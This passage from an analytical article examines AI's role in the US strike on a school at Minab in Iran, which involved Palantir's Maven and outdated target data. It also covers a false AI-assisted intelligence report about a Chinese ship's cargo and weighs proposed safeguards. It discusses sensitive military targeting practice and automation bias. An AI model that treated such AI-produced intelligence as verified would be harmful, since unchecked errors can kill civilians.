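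AI's role in the Minab strike is therefore not established. The evidence suggests that AI did not produce the false label. AI is a plausible reason nobody caught the label in time, but this rests on a few unnamed officials' descriptions of a report that the public has not seen.

The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it had this software. During the Kosovo war, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, working from outdated maps, thought the building belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin". Old data and misplaced trust between agencies can therefore cause such a strike without the software. Maven may have let staff send many more old entries through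 the same weak checks in a day.

### An investigation that stays unpublished

Cohen reports that within a week the military had finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the US had probably carried out the strike. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that not ordering it was unprecedented for such a notable strike.

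A general from outside Central Command ran a separate investigation and reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then held on to it and let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said in interviews. US forces were still striking Iran at the time, and commanders could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

A US official told Cohen instead that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the strike needed to be reviewed by people who had no part in it. The official attributed the delay since April to the need to look further into failures that went back years. That is a fair reason to take time over a final report, but a weaker one for keeping the interim lessons from officers who were still choosing targets.

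On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump had first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said of it that "mistakes are made", and in July he told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the report was not credible.

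The usual legal defence is that an officer acted reasonably on a bad file. That is harder to argue in the Minab case if commanders knew the file was old and newer images were available. A court would still need to know who saw the warnings and how they understood them, details that the Pentagon's report presumably contains.

On 15 October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released before the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Crust News, the report had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

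### How Palantir changed Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the intelligence behind a target again. The company told Bloomberg that the functions look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Keating writes that Maven is meant to do this before it makes a recommendation.

This is a sensible use of software, because a program can check the dates on thousands of entries without the errors that fatigue causes in people. It is similar to using AI as a third reader in breast screening. But Maven can compare only the records it can reach. If the 2019 note is still in a system not connected to Maven, the new function will not find it. Another flag also won't help much if commanders may dismiss it, as they reportedly dismissed the database warnings.

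Officers may also check less because they know the software now looks for errors. Some reportedly trusted Maven to look for errors before it was able to. Palantir and the Pentagon do not appear to have published any test of how many outdated targets the new functions catch, or how many valid ones they flag by mistake.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

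An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which misidentified the ship's cargo. The military prepared to board the ship and already had planes in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating writes that one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war" with China. However, boarding the ship might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis.

CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI. A chatbot might have invented the cargo, mistranslated a document or drawn a bad inference from accurate shipping records. The analyst might also have misread a correct answer. Nobody has shown that the analyst had any evidence against the AI's answer, so it is premature for Keating to call the case a textbook example of automation bias. If the analyst had no other evidence, the mistake was to send out a claim from a single unverified source.

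Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found the story believable. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

AI had a clearer role here than at Minab, because the false claim came from work that an analyst did with AI. The outcome was also much better, but the published accounts do not show how much credit human checking deserves. If a reviewer traced the claim to its source and found nothing there, the system worked, though very late. The same system could easily fail next time if someone came across the truth only by chance.

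### Whether the proposals would have stopped either error

| Proposal | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver with the same information | Probably not | Unknown |
| Second, recent source of data | Very likely, if someone had to look at it | Likely, if a good source existed |
| Five-second minimum | No | No |
| Days of extra time | Quite possibly | Quite possibly |
| Audit of the data beforehand | Only if someone had to act on the result | Probably not |

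A second officer with the same file would probably have approved the Minab strike too, because the main sign of a problem was the warning about old data, and senior commanders had already decided to go ahead despite it. A reviewer from another command, with a veto and no responsibility for the schedule, might have refused. This is conjecture, and a reviewer who refused every entry with a warning would have stopped the strike on the school but also held up strikes on many valid targets.

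Many people read the report about the ship, and it still led to planes taking off. A large readership is therefore not a check, but the case does not show what one named reviewer responsible for testing the claim would have done. A two-person rule limited to lethal decisions would not have applied, because the military was planning to board the ship, not sink it. But the possible consequences were worse than those of most air strikes, so anyone drafting such a rule might want it to cover operations against another nuclear power.

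Of the proposals, the facts of the Minab strike best support the one for a second source. Satellite images had shown the fence for about ten years, and a recent one showed people playing in the yard. An analyst who compared the DIA's label with that image would have had good reason to stop the strike. We can only guess whether a hurried analyst would have looked closely enough, but the image was much easier to read than one of a warehouse roof.

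The military already expected its staff to update old data with newer images, so another rule requiring this could fail in the same way. The rule would be more likely to work if the software blocked an old entry from being passed on until someone attached a recent image, and if any commander who overrode the block had to sign for that particular target. Signing 1,000 separate exceptions would at least make the scale of the risk obvious.

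Representative Beyer's second-source clause does not require a recent source, so an officer might have complied by consulting the DIA's own entry. Senator Schiff's requirement to tell operators about data quality would probably have made little difference either, because the databases already displayed warnings.

A second source that did not depend on the analyst's AI work should have exposed the false claim about the ship's cargo. But there may not have been such a source, because the contents of a sealed container at sea are hard to check. A commander who fears that nuclear components are about to disappear also may not want to wait for confirmation.

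**More time.** Americans for Responsible Innovation's five-second minimum would not have covered either case, since neither involved an autonomous weapon engaging a target. Several more days of preparation might well have saved the school, because staff reportedly ran out of time to update the lower-priority targets, though how many days they needed is unknown. The entry had also been wrong for about ten years, so the military had plenty of time to correct it before the war.

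The planned boarding is some evidence that delay helps. Someone found the error after the report went out but before anyone reached the ship, so a faster operation might have ended in a boarding. How much any particular waiting period would help is conjecture.

**Audits and shared records.** An audit in 2025 could have counted how many Iranian entries were years out of date and reported the number to Congress. It would have been much less likely to find the school. If auditors had drawn 456 cases at random from a list of 5,500 targets, any particular target would have had about an 8% chance of being picked. An automated check of every date would have flagged the school's entry, but the databases were already doing something similar. An audit could have added pressure from outside the command to fix the problem before a war began.

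A common policy requiring all the agencies' systems to pass their corrections to the main database might have protected the school better. The analyst's 2019 note could then have led to the building's removal from the list seven years before the strike. This optimistically assumes that the agencies would have connected their systems and that someone would have acted on the note, but no one would have had to notice anything new.

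An audit afterward would have come too late to help the ship. But if the analyst's AI system kept logs, an auditor could at least find out whether the model invented the cargo, and other analysts could learn what to watch for.

### The dispute over speed

Two days before CNN disclosed the false report, a congressional hearing discussed the pace of AI targeting. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human Rights Watch had called in March for a hearing on AI's role in choosing targets.

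The Minab strike partly supports the witnesses, because people approved the target and their approval did not protect the school. But the demand for speed reportedly came from Pentagon leaders, who asked for targets faster than staff could verify them. Maven made it possible to meet that demand, but AI did not force staff to work that fast. A slower program would have helped only by making that pace impossible.

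The military argues that speed and precision save lives. The argument from speed is strong for mobile launchers and aircraft, and it explains why staff updated those entries first. It is much weaker for the building next to the naval base, which had stood on the same block for years, though boats might have left the base itself if the attack had come later. US forces could have struck the launchers on the first day and waited to strike any fixed target with old data until someone had looked at a new image.

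The weapon's precision does not answer the criticism either. The New York Times' analysis indicates that a precision strike severely damaged the school, so the weapon seems to have gone where Central Command sent it. Accurate weapons reduce the harm from missing a target, but they don't prevent people from choosing the wrong one, and may make that mistake deadlier because the missile hits the center of the building.

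### Comparing the war with earlier campaigns

The best test of the military's case would be whether civilians died at a lower rate than in earlier American air campaigns, but the published figures do not allow this comparison. The prosecutor's count for Minab alone comes to 2.8 civilian deaths for every 100 targets that US forces had hit by 11 March. This is a minimum because it leaves out any civilians killed in other strikes. A total for the whole war from Iranian authorities would not give the US rate either, because it would include deaths from Israel's bombing of Iran.

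Crust News calls Minab the deadliest American strike since 1991, and KTNV places it among the worst cases of civilian harm from US operations in two decades. Its exact rank depends on disputed death counts. The US military acknowledged at least 105 civilian deaths from a 2017 strike in the Iraqi city of Mosul, and some local estimates were much higher. One strike also does not show how often the others hit the wrong place. A campaign that included Minab could still have a lower error rate than earlier wars, or it could include dozens of smaller mistakes in places that no reporter has visited.

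The Pentagon could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its civilian casualty assessment for each strike, including how old the newest evidence was and whether Maven had nominated the target. It would first have to complete those assessments with the few civilian-harm staff it has left.
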